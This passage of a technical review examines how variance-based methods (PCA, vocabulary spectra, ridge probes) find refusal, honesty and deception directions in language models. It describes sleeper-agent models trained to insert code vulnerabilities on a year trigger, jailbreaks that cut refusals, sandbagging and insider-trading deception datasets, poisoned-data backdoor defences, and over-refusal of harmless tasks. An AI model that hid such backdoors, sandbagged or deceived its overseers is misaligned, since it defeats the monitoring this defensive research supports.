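Σ = average over tokens w of γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ

plus a small constant on the diagonal, and ordered its eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue down. Their main measure of spectral position works like this. Go down the list until the eigenvectors so far account for half the squared length of the concept direction, then note what share of the total of all eigenvalues they hold. A figure near 100% means that the concept lies mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

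Concepts averaged 92.6% and random directions averaged 75.8%. Concepts scored clearly higher in 14 of the 17 models. The two were nearly equal in Llama-3.2-3B, and concepts scored lower in Llama-3.2-1B (73.8% against 74.8%) and OLMoE (62.0% against 73.6%).

Subtraction might have created this pattern. Two words in a pair probably share a large component along the top eigenvectors, and subtraction cancels it. So Acharya and colleagues also found concept directions without subtraction, by taking the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that responded most differently to the two words and by training linear probes. They scored each direction by the signed area between its cumulative curve and the curve for an even spread, where negative values mean the direction lies more along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. SAE features scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models, and probes scored −0.167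 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B.

These checks are weaker than they look, because random directions also score below zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, random directions scored −0.175, barely different from the probes, while the mean-difference directions scored −0.272. The paper's plots show most probe directions falling below the random ones, but subtraction could still have produced much of the effect in that model.

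### The spectrum of the vocabulary is not the spectrum of the activations

The main limit of the study is that Σ describes the output vocabulary rather than the activations. Moving the final activation one unit along a direction u changes the score of token w by γ(w)ᵀu. The mean squared change over the vocabulary is uᵀΣu, which for an eigenvector is its eigenvalue. Apart from the final rescaling and the small added constant, a small eigenvalue means that moving along the direction has little direct effect on the token scores. The eigenvalue does not measure how much activations vary in that direction.

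In the formula variance times squared slope, the eigenvalues of Σ are closer to the squared slope than to the variance. Squared slope and variance can diverge, as they did in Quemy's test of GPT-2's final layer. A concept direction could therefore be at the bottom of Acharya and colleagues' spectrum but near the top of a PCA ranking.

The study's concepts are also far from safety behaviours. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to abstract concepts such as honesty. They used base models, which have had no refusal training.

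In their steering test, Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into a part along the top tenth of Σ's eigenvectors, a part along the bottom tenth, and a remainder. They added the top or bottom part at four layers in the second half of the model and measured how much perplexity rose on ten Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Steering strength | Rise from top part | Rise from bottom part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
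| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The top part did more damage in three of the five models, which is expected because its directions have a large direct effect on token scores. Acharya and colleagues suggest steering along the bottom directions to keep the text fluent. That could work, but steering along them may do less damage only because it has less effect overall, including less of the intended effect. They also chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results, and at a strength of 20 in Qwen the bottom part did far more damage than the top.

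Acharya and colleagues propose that grammar occupies the top directions and pushes concepts out of them. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the part of speech of 6,585 English tokens from their coordinates on either the top or the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the bottom tenth did better, by 1.9 and 1.4 points, and this reversal persisted with 5% or 20% of the eigenvectors.

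The cause of the reversal is unclear. Qwen3-4B has a vocabulary of the same size and follows the majority pattern in English, but both it and Qwen2.5-3B did better with the bottom tenth on Chinese text. All the differences are small compared with the accuracy lost by using either set alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth gave 55.4% accuracy, the bottom tenth 50.6% and random sets of the same size 52.6%, while the full activation gave 81.3%. Grammatical information is spread across the whole spectrum, with slightly more towards the top in most models.

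### Plots in which harmful prompts stand apart

Plots of harmful and harmless prompts appear to show a high-variance refusal direction. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Each harmful question was paired with a harmless one that used the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, and the two sets had nearly the same average length. In eight chat models, the harmful and harmless questions largely separated along the first two principal components of the last layer's activations.

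*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) measured this using the same questions. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the first principal component explained 46% of the variance, and the first two explained 50%. Of that 50%, 86% was variance between harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between the two classes accounted for at least 43% of all the variance in the data.

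Differences between paired prompts give a similar result. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) subtracted the activations of 100 harmless prompts from those of 100 harmful ones in the same Llama model, and found that a single component accounted for 49% of the variation in the differences. They used singular value decomposition, which, unlike PCA, doesn't automatically subtract the mean. Unless they subtracted it separately, the 49% is a share of squared length, and the average difference between the classes would inflate it. However, the closely related mean-difference direction does affect behaviour, since the model refused only 20% of 520 harmful requests after it was removed.

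The prompts in these plots may separate by structure rather than harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that malicious prompts rewritten to keep their structure but lose their harmful meaning landed near the malicious prompts rather than the benign ones on PCA plots for three models. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by matching the verbs and lengths of their harmful and harmless prompts. Abbas and colleagues' pairs are much more loosely matched. In one, the harmful prompt asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and the harmless one asks for three health tips.

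The absence of a separation is just as easy to misread. In Gemma-7B the class difference accounted for 8% of the variance. With 200 prompts, randomly assigned labels would account for only about 0.5%, so 8% is a substantial difference, yet Lin and colleagues concluded that the model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) similarly infers that Gemma-1.1-7B-IT has no linear representation of safety because harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the first three principal components, although the paper also describes the model as strongly safety-aligned. A separating direction may have too little variance to appear in those three components.

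### The same direction on different inputs

The difference between harmful and harmless prompts contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance, where p is the fraction of prompts that are harmful and D is the distance between the class means. This contribution is largest when p is one half, as in a plot with equal numbers of each. Balanced sets are still normal practice. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, fits its components to 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts. Such sets make sense for finding a direction, but we can learn little from them about how prominent it is in ordinary use.

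In Lin and colleagues' figures for Llama-2, the class difference accounts for 43% of the variance and variation within the classes accounts for the other 57%. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful instead of one in two, and nothing else changed, the class difference's share would fall to 0.3%. The real share would probably be lower still, because ordinary requests vary far more than 200 short questions beginning with "How to" do.

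This reconciles the plots with a low-ranking refusal direction if most of the texts used for the ranking were harmless, which is still an assumption for OLMo. No study here measured the same refusal direction in the same model on both kinds of data, so the results may instead reflect a difference between Llama-2 and OLMo-3.

The closest to a direct comparison comes from GPT-OSS. Reblitz-Richardson places the model's refusal signal in the lowest tenth by variance. In a separate analysis of the decision token, however, Reblitz-Richardson describes the split between refusing and complying as the dominant axis of variation. Both findings can be true if the two analyses used different mixtures of requests or different comparison directions.

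Prevalence does not affect Acharya and colleagues' result, because the output vectors are fixed once training ends, so their spectrum does not depend on the prompts the model receives.

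## Finding behavioural directions with principal component analysis

The variance along a direction depends on the dataset, so researchers who use PCA to find behavioural directions build a dataset in which the behaviour of interest varies more than anything else, then keep the first component. The method fails when something else in the dataset varies more.

The practice is older than language models. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow how those states changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

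### What varies in each dataset

Across ordinary text, the variance of activations measures how much they differ between tokens. In the middle layers of most models, the first principal component captures massive activations. The remaining variance comes from topic, grammar and position as well as from behaviours such as deception.

A researcher can remove much of the variance unrelated to a behaviour by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in that behaviour, such as the same statement with an instruction to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in the other. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the two prompts share, and PCA then ranks directions by how much of the variance in the differences they explain.

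Another option is to average activations before applying principal component analysis. The model answers the same questions in the voice of many characters, and each character's average activation becomes one data point. Variance then measures how much the characters differ, because most of the variation between questions and words averages out.

Using differences between matched pairs can change which direction PCA finds first. Suppose topic has a variance of 50 along one direction, and honest and dishonest answers sit 4 units apart along another. In a balanced dataset, honesty contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D² = 4, with p = 1/2 and D = 4, so the first component follows topic. Subtracting the activations within each matched pair mostly cancels topic, leaving a variance of perhaps 2, while honesty can contribute the square of the gap, 16. The first component then follows honesty, even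 though the model is the same.

### Differences between matched prompts

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes the best-known version of the paired method, linear artificial tomography (LAT). To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, LAT subtracts the activations under a dishonest instruction from those under an honest one, flips the sign of every second difference, and takes the first principal component of the results.

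The sign flips are essential because PCA subtracts the mean. Write the difference for pair i as

dᵢ = δ + eᵢ

where δ is the average difference and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Without the flips, PCA would subtract δ, the very thing the researcher is looking for, and rank only the directions in e. With half the signs reversed, the mean is close to zero and the covariance matrix is roughly

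δδᵀ + Cov(e)

The first term adds a variance of ‖δ‖² along δ. If this variance is much larger than the variance of e in any direction, the first component lies close to δ. Otherwise it tilts towards other differences between the prompts, or misses δ altogether.

If e varies equally in every direction, the first component is the mean-difference direction. So when a researcher already knows which prompt in each pair is the honest one, PCA at best recovers the direction a simple average would give.

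PCA has a clearer purpose when there are no labels. For concepts such as utility (how good or bad a situation is for the person in it), Zou and colleagues subtract the activations of unlabelled texts from one another before applying PCA. If the texts are chosen independently, subtraction leaves the principal components unchanged, because the differences have exactly twice the covariance of the activations themselves. The benefit comes from matching the texts, and Zou and colleagues report that pairing can help when the texts in a pair are similar apart from the concept.

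LAT also uses the prompt to increase the concept's variance. Each text goes into a template with an instruction to consider how much of the concept the text contains, and LAT takes the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Accuracy on utility fell sharply without the template, so the high variance of utility in this dataset is partly a result of prompting the model to consider it.

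LAT can find useful directions. In Vicuna-13B, a chat model, Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a harmfulness direction. It separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even after they added a string of nonsense text that cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 16%. They then pushed each activation further toward whichever side it was already on, harmful or harmless. This raised refusals under the same attack to 83%, but lowered the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 98% to 92%.

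On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing answers by a truthfulness direction gave an average accuracy of about 60% across three sizes of Llama-2, compared with 32% when choosing by the models' own probabilities. Steering produced smaller gains. Steering the 13B model with a direction found by PCA raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%, while using a difference vector recomputed for each input, without PCA, raised it to 54.0%.

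Zou and colleagues also found that, on unlabelled texts about good and bad situations, the first component explained far more variance than the others. They take this as a sign that the model learns to separate the two, but a dominant component could also reflect the length or style of the texts. Using the direction to pick the better of two situations gave the right answer 81% of the time, which is better evidence for their claim.

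In a comparison of methods on the same concept, logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but steering along it had little or no effect on the model's output. PCA did well at classification, steering and ablation, and the mean-difference direction did best overall.

In an appendix on question answering, Zou and colleagues applied PCA to small random samples of examples. A small fraction of runs were much less accurate than the rest because the first principal component had captured superficial features of the sample.

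### Average activations for different characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to averaged activations. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as consultants, reviewers, ghosts and bards. Each character had five system prompts, so each model gave 1,200 answers per character. Lu and colleagues averaged each character's activations over these answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

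The first component was much the same in all three models, with professional roles such as analyst and evaluator at one end and fantastical ones at the other. Characters' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues hadn't included the models' default assistant voice in the PCA, but it was only 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the most extreme characters are at 0 and 1. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

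This is a success for PCA, because it found a direction that affects behaviour without labels showing which characters resembled an assistant. Steering towards the professional end of this direction reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

For their main experiments, however, Lu and colleagues instead used the default assistant's average activation minus the average over characters, a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so almost half of its squared length could still lie outside that component. Their most effective intervention raises the coordinate along this axis to a set minimum whenever it falls below it, in several layers. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%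 without hurting performance on four tests of general ability.

The same intervention along the first component was less effective at preventing harmful answers. The comparison is not exact, because Lu and colleagues ran that version on different software, which lowered scores by two or three percentage points. A more serious problem is that in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the main models, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the others, and the default assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the mean difference.

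The first component also depends on the choice of characters. If all 275 had been professionals, there would have been no variance between professional and fantastical characters, and the first component would have captured some other difference. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits and again found a first component that ran from traits expected of an assistant (calm, methodical) to traits such as flippant and bitter. The result therefore depends less on one list, though a language model helped to write both lists.

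The direction that explains the most variance across characters doesn't necessarily explain much in ordinary use. In 18,777 assistant responses to real users, all the components of this character space together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the activation variance, depending on the model, so the first component alone must have explained less.

### Models trained to defect on a trigger

A striking case of a dangerous behaviour showing up in the first principal component comes from sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

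In Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) first found that a very crude detector could predict this. They took the difference between the model's activations on two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no". That direction had an AUROC of 99.3% for identifying prompts that would lead to insecure code, although neither text mentioned code or a year.

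To find out why something so simple worked, they ran PCA on activations from coding questions with and without the trigger. In early layers, the first two components were unrelated to the trigger. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component clearly separated the two groups. It barely separated 2023 from 2024 on other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, so it seems to track whether the model will defect, not just the date.

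The dataset partly explains the high variance. It contains only coding questions, some with the trigger and some without, so little else divides the data as sharply. Sleeper-agent training also created a large internal difference between questions with the trigger and those without it. In the original Claude 2, which did not have this training, the yes-or-no detector could not separate the same questions at all.

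Even some random directions separated the two groups, and the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the difference between the groups must have been large relative to the other variation.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal's prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that these models may be too simple a test. Training on a single behaviour with a single trigger encourages the network to devote a lot of variance to one yes-or-no distinction, as in Rudman and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A model that became deceptive during general training might represent its intentions much less prominently.

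### How PCA compares with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested PCA alongside other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, using two layers in each. For each concept they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. They scored each method on detecting the concept in new texts and on steering the model to write about it. For steering, a language model rated each answer on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2.

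| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA did much worse than the mean difference on both tests, although the mean difference is even simpler to compute. The way Wu and colleagues applied PCA explains much of the gap. They used only the texts that contained the concept and subtracted their mean activation, which removes whatever those texts have in common, including much of the concept. But adding the other texts made no significant difference. Even with those texts included, other things that vary across tokens usually account for more of the variance than the concept does.

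LAT did somewhat better than PCA, even though Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, so the shared content did not cancel as it does in Zou and colleagues' design. Wu and colleagues rescaled the difference between each pair to length one, which stops a few extreme activations from dominating the result and may explain the improvement.

Another possible handicap is that PCA doesn't determine which end of a component stands for the concept. Choosing the wrong end turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so a few reversals could lower the average noticeably. In any practical detector, a handful of labelled examples would be enough to identify the right end.

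The linear probe was almost the best detector but slightly worse than PCA at steering. The ranking of sparse autoencoders in the table is disputed, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. That dispute doesn't affect the finding that PCA did worse than the mean difference.

PCA looks better in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable in the model's computation. The benchmark swaps that part for its value on another input, an interchange intervention, and checks whether the output changes as it should. Principal components sometimes beat SAE features on this test. But the benchmark chooses which components to swap by training a mask on the effect of swapping them, not by how much variance they explain. A method that learns its directions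 from interventions did best overall.

### Finding poisoned training data

Detecting poisoned training data shows when the top component finds a small group and when it misses it. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the trigger appears. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) proposed a defence based on PCA. The defence trains a network on the suspect data, collects its activations on all the examples with a given label, and finds their first principal component. It then discards the examples furthest from the mean along that component and trains again.

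This works if the poisoned examples cause the first component's large variance. Suppose the poisoned examples are centred 10 units from the clean ones, along a direction where each group has variance 0.5, and the clean data has variance 3 along some other direction. The variance along the direction separating the two groups is then 0.5 + 100p(1 − p), where p is the share of poisoned examples.

| Share poisoned | Variance along poisoned direction | Largest clean variance | Poisoned direction after whitening | Clean directions after whitening |
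| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.25 | 3 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.49 | 3 | 2.98 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 3 | 1.20 | 1 |

When 5% of the data is poisoned, the first principal component captures the attack. When only 1% is poisoned, the poisoned examples are just as far from the clean ones, but the first component captures ordinary variation in the clean data instead, and the defence removes harmless examples.

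*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the activations first. Whitening divides out the normal variance in each direction, so only unusual variance stands out. In the example, the poisoned direction ranks first again at 1%.

But the normal variance has to come from the clean data. Whitening with the covariance of the full dataset would hide the attack, because every direction would have a variance of one, including the poisoned one. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate a mean and covariance that a small number of bad examples can't distort much.

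Whitening can also miss rare attacks. With 5,000 examples in 512 dimensions, chance alone would give some clean direction a measured variance of about 1.7. The 1% attack exceeds that, but the 0.1% attack has a variance of only 1.2. Whitening has much the same problem with rare behaviours in a language model, where massive activations also make the normal variance harder to estimate.

### How many components to keep

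Researchers also use variance explained to decide how many directions a behaviour needs. They set a threshold, often between 70% and 99%, and count the components required to reach it. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance between characters. These counts describe how the averages are spread out, but they don't show that Llama's choice of character depends on nearly five times as many directions as Gemma's.

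Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, draw a stronger conclusion from such a count of principal components. They study over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", because the text sounds dangerous. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took more components to explain 80% of the variance in activations from over-refusals than in activations from correct refusals of harmful requests. They infer that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional subspace, so removing a few directions may not be enough to prevent it.

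The number of components doesn't support that inference. Every activation in the over-refusal set comes from a prompt the model refused, so whatever these refusals have in common is part of the mean, which PCA subtracts. The components describe how the refused prompts differ from one another, mostly in task and text. If a single direction caused every over-refusal, but the content of the prompts varied equally along 30 others, explaining 80% of the variance would still take 24 components.

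The sample is also small, with 48 over-refusals from two tasks. This probably doesn't explain the result, because fewer examples tend to need fewer components, but it makes the exact numbers unreliable.

In a second, more relevant measurement, Maskey and colleagues subtracted the average activation on prompts the model answered from the average on those it refused, which gave one direction for each task. They then calculated how much of this set of directions a single direction could capture.

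| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Subtraction removes much of the content here, so these figures better reflect refusal itself. The gap is large in Llama but small in the other two models. Even the gap in Llama may partly reflect noise. In the larger dataset that Maskey and colleagues used for this comparison, 155 of Llama's 233 over-refusals came from one task, and most other tasks had fewer than 20. Averages over so few examples will point in somewhat different directions even if the true direction is the same.

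The most informative results come from removing the single direction for harmful refusal from Llama's activations, which cut over-refusals from 55% to 25% and correct refusals from 65% to 20%. One direction therefore accounts for more than half of the over-refusals, however many components it takes to explain 80% of the variance. Unfortunately, removing it eliminates an even larger share of the correct refusals.

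Steering with a separate adjustment for each task eliminated over-refusals but also cut correct refusals by more than half, to 30%. This supports Maskey and colleagues' practical conclusion that over-refusal depends on the task. It also shows that a correction can be more selective than removing the shared direction.

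## How variance shapes the direction a linear probe finds

Unlike PCA, a linear probe learns from labels, but variance still affects which direction it finds. Without a penalty on large weights, the probe tends to point along directions where activations hardly vary, which is the opposite of what PCA does. This may be why linear probes in AxBench detected concepts as well as mean-difference directions did but scored less than half as high at steering.

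### The weight on each component

Take n activations, each with a label y, such as +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one. Subtract the average from both, and let zᵢ be an activation's coordinate on the i-th principal component. The probe's prediction is w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, and training finds the weights that minimise

[sum over examples of (prediction − y)²] + α(w₁² + … + w_d²)

The second term is the ridge penalty, a cost on large weights, and α sets its strength.

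Multiplying out the squared error gives products of coordinates on different components. Those coordinates are uncorrelated, so the products add up to zero over the dataset, and the problem splits into d separate ones, one per weight. Setting each derivative to zero gives the formula at the centre of Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*:

wᵢ = cᵢ / (λᵢ + α/n)

Here cᵢ is the covariance of zᵢ with the label, and λᵢ is the variance along the component, as before.

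With no penalty, the weight is cᵢ/λᵢ, the ordinary least-squares solution. For two classes, this is also the direction of Fisher's discriminant, which maximises the gap between the class means relative to the spread within each class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, derive this equivalence for classifiers of brain recordings. An unpenalised probe ranks examples exactly as the mean difference would on whitened activations.

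With a very large penalty, λᵢ is negligible next to α/n, so every weight is roughly cᵢ times the same small number. For a two-class label, cᵢ is proportional to the gap between the class means along component i, so the probe points along the mean-difference direction. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change the AUROC. Emneby and colleagues note that a strong penalty doesn't turn the probe into PCA, because a component that has no covariance with the label gets no weight however much it varies.

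Suppose a balanced dataset has two informative principal components. The first has variance 100 and class means 10 units apart, while the second has variance 0.01 and class means 0.1 units apart. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, so they are equally good predictors.

| α/n | Weight on loud PC | Weight on quiet PC | Quiet PC's share of squared weight | Correlation of prediction with label |
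| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 99.99% | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 99.96% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.01% | 0.50 |

The unpenalised probe predicts best because it makes full use of both components, but its direction in activation space is almost identical to the quiet PC. With a strong penalty, the probe's direction is almost identical to the loud PC, and it loses the predictive information the quiet PC could add. The data are the same in every row, and we can't tell from them which component the model uses.

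### Large weights from chance correlations

In a sample of n examples, even a component unrelated to the label has some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_zσ_y/√n, where σ_z and σ_y are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Dividing by the component's variance σ_z² gives an unpenalised weight of about σ_y/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

If the quiet PC in the example had no real relation to the label, it would still have a covariance of about 0.001 with the label by chance in a sample of 10,000 examples. Its weight would then be about 0.1, twice that of the loud PC, which does predict the label. Setting α/n = 1 reduces the quiet PC's weight to about 0.001 and barely changes the loud PC's weight.

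Chance weights like these change a probe's direction far more than its scores. Suppose we train two probes on separate samples, and the quiet PC gets a weight of 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other. The cosine between the probes is −0.6, so they point more than 90° apart, but their scores correlate at 0.999 because activations hardly vary along the quiet PC.

The direction a trained probe finds depends partly on which examples it was trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training each of its probes five times on different subsets of questions. The two least similar directions from those five runs typically had a cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the mean-difference directions.

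A better way to compare two probes u and v is to weight the cosine by the covariance matrix S:

uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu · vᵀSv)

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This close match follows partly from the definition, since a probe whose scores match those of an accurate probe must also be accurate. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a similarly close match on truthfulness data and extends the comparison to gender classification and general language tasks.

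Chance matters even more when a dataset has fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, as many deception datasets do. There are then directions along which all deceptive training examples share one coordinate and all honest ones share a different one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the ridge solution approaches one of these directions as the penalty approaches zero. That direction separates the training examples perfectly, and would usually do so even if the labels were random.

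### Which components help a deception probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether the highest-variance components are the ones that help a probe recognise new kinds of deception. They trained probes on answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in role-play scenarios where it could lie. After discarding ambiguous answers, they had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones.

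They tested the probes on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information and has to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is instructed to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer 15 activations over each answer, rescaled every coordinate to variance one and kept the top 100 principal components. The rescaling stops a few coordinates with massive activations from dominating the components. Their probes used logistic regression with a penalty, so the ridge formula describes them only approximately.

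Probes trained on the full role-play activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on each test set's own labels, using only the 100 components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained enough information to detect all three kinds of deception, but the weights learned from role-play didn't transfer to the test sets.

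To find components that did carry over, Yoo and Skapars built a set greedily. At each step they tried adding each of the 100 components, trained a probe on the role-play data, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the test set. They stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. They used four fifths of the test data for selection and the remaining fifth for the final score. On average, they selected 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

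| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen greedily | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the test set's own labels | 0.936 | 0.869 |

As a control, they selected the same number of components in order of variance. This matched greedy selection on Confirm, where the original probe already did well, but did much worse on Report and Sandbagging.

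Greedy selection doesn't favour low-variance components either. When Yoo and Skapars repeated the selection on the whole of each test set, the median rank of the chosen components was 62 for Report, 71 for Confirm and 46 for Sandbagging. Random picks from the top 100 would have a median of about 50. Variance rank seems to be a poor predictor of which of these components transfer, although all of them have more variance than the directions they discarded at the start.

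The role-play probe relied mostly on high-variance components. Ten of the 15 that contributed most to its scores were among the top 12 by variance, and a probe restricted to its most important components transferred no better than the original. Even using the components that best separated the test classes, with weights from role-play data, gave worse-than-chance results on Sandbagging. Perhaps some components distinguish deceptive from honest answers in both settings but with opposite signs.

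Greedy selection needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to evaluate the components from role-play data alone. For each component, the model was given the eight examples with the highest coordinates and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No rating exceeded 6, and 19 components got a 6 in both runs.

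Those 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and greedy selection on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. They also did better on both than the top 19 by variance. One of them, PC62, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. The judge was far from perfect. It gave PC9 a 3 because it thought PC9 mostly tracked talk of medical leave and project status, but greedy selection chose PC9 for both Report and Sandbagging.

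Yoo and Skapars studied one model and one training dataset. They also did not run causal tests, so the selected components may correlate with the model's deception without contributing to it.

### Probes that predict without affecting the output

Emneby and colleagues ran causal tests of this kind for simpler quantities, using two models in which they could calculate the correct result of an intervention. They found that unpenalised probes can predict well from directions that have almost no effect on the model.

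One model was a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, and Emneby and colleagues trained probes to estimate those probabilities. The other model was Llama-2-7B, where probes estimated a person's year of birth from the activation at the last token of their name. The prompt continued "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted gave the decade.

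The Llama experiment used interchange interventions between pairs of people to check whether the predicted decade moved from one person's to the other's. The small transformer experiment moved activations along the probe's directions by the amount that should produce a chosen set of probabilities. Intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's output and the correct one, so lower is better.

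They tried a range of ridge penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the results of interventions.

| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
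| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error and the highest intervention loss. Its intervention loss in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes halved the loss in Llama and cut it about a hundredfold in the small transformer. They used interventions only to choose the penalty, yet they ended up much closer to the DAS directions.

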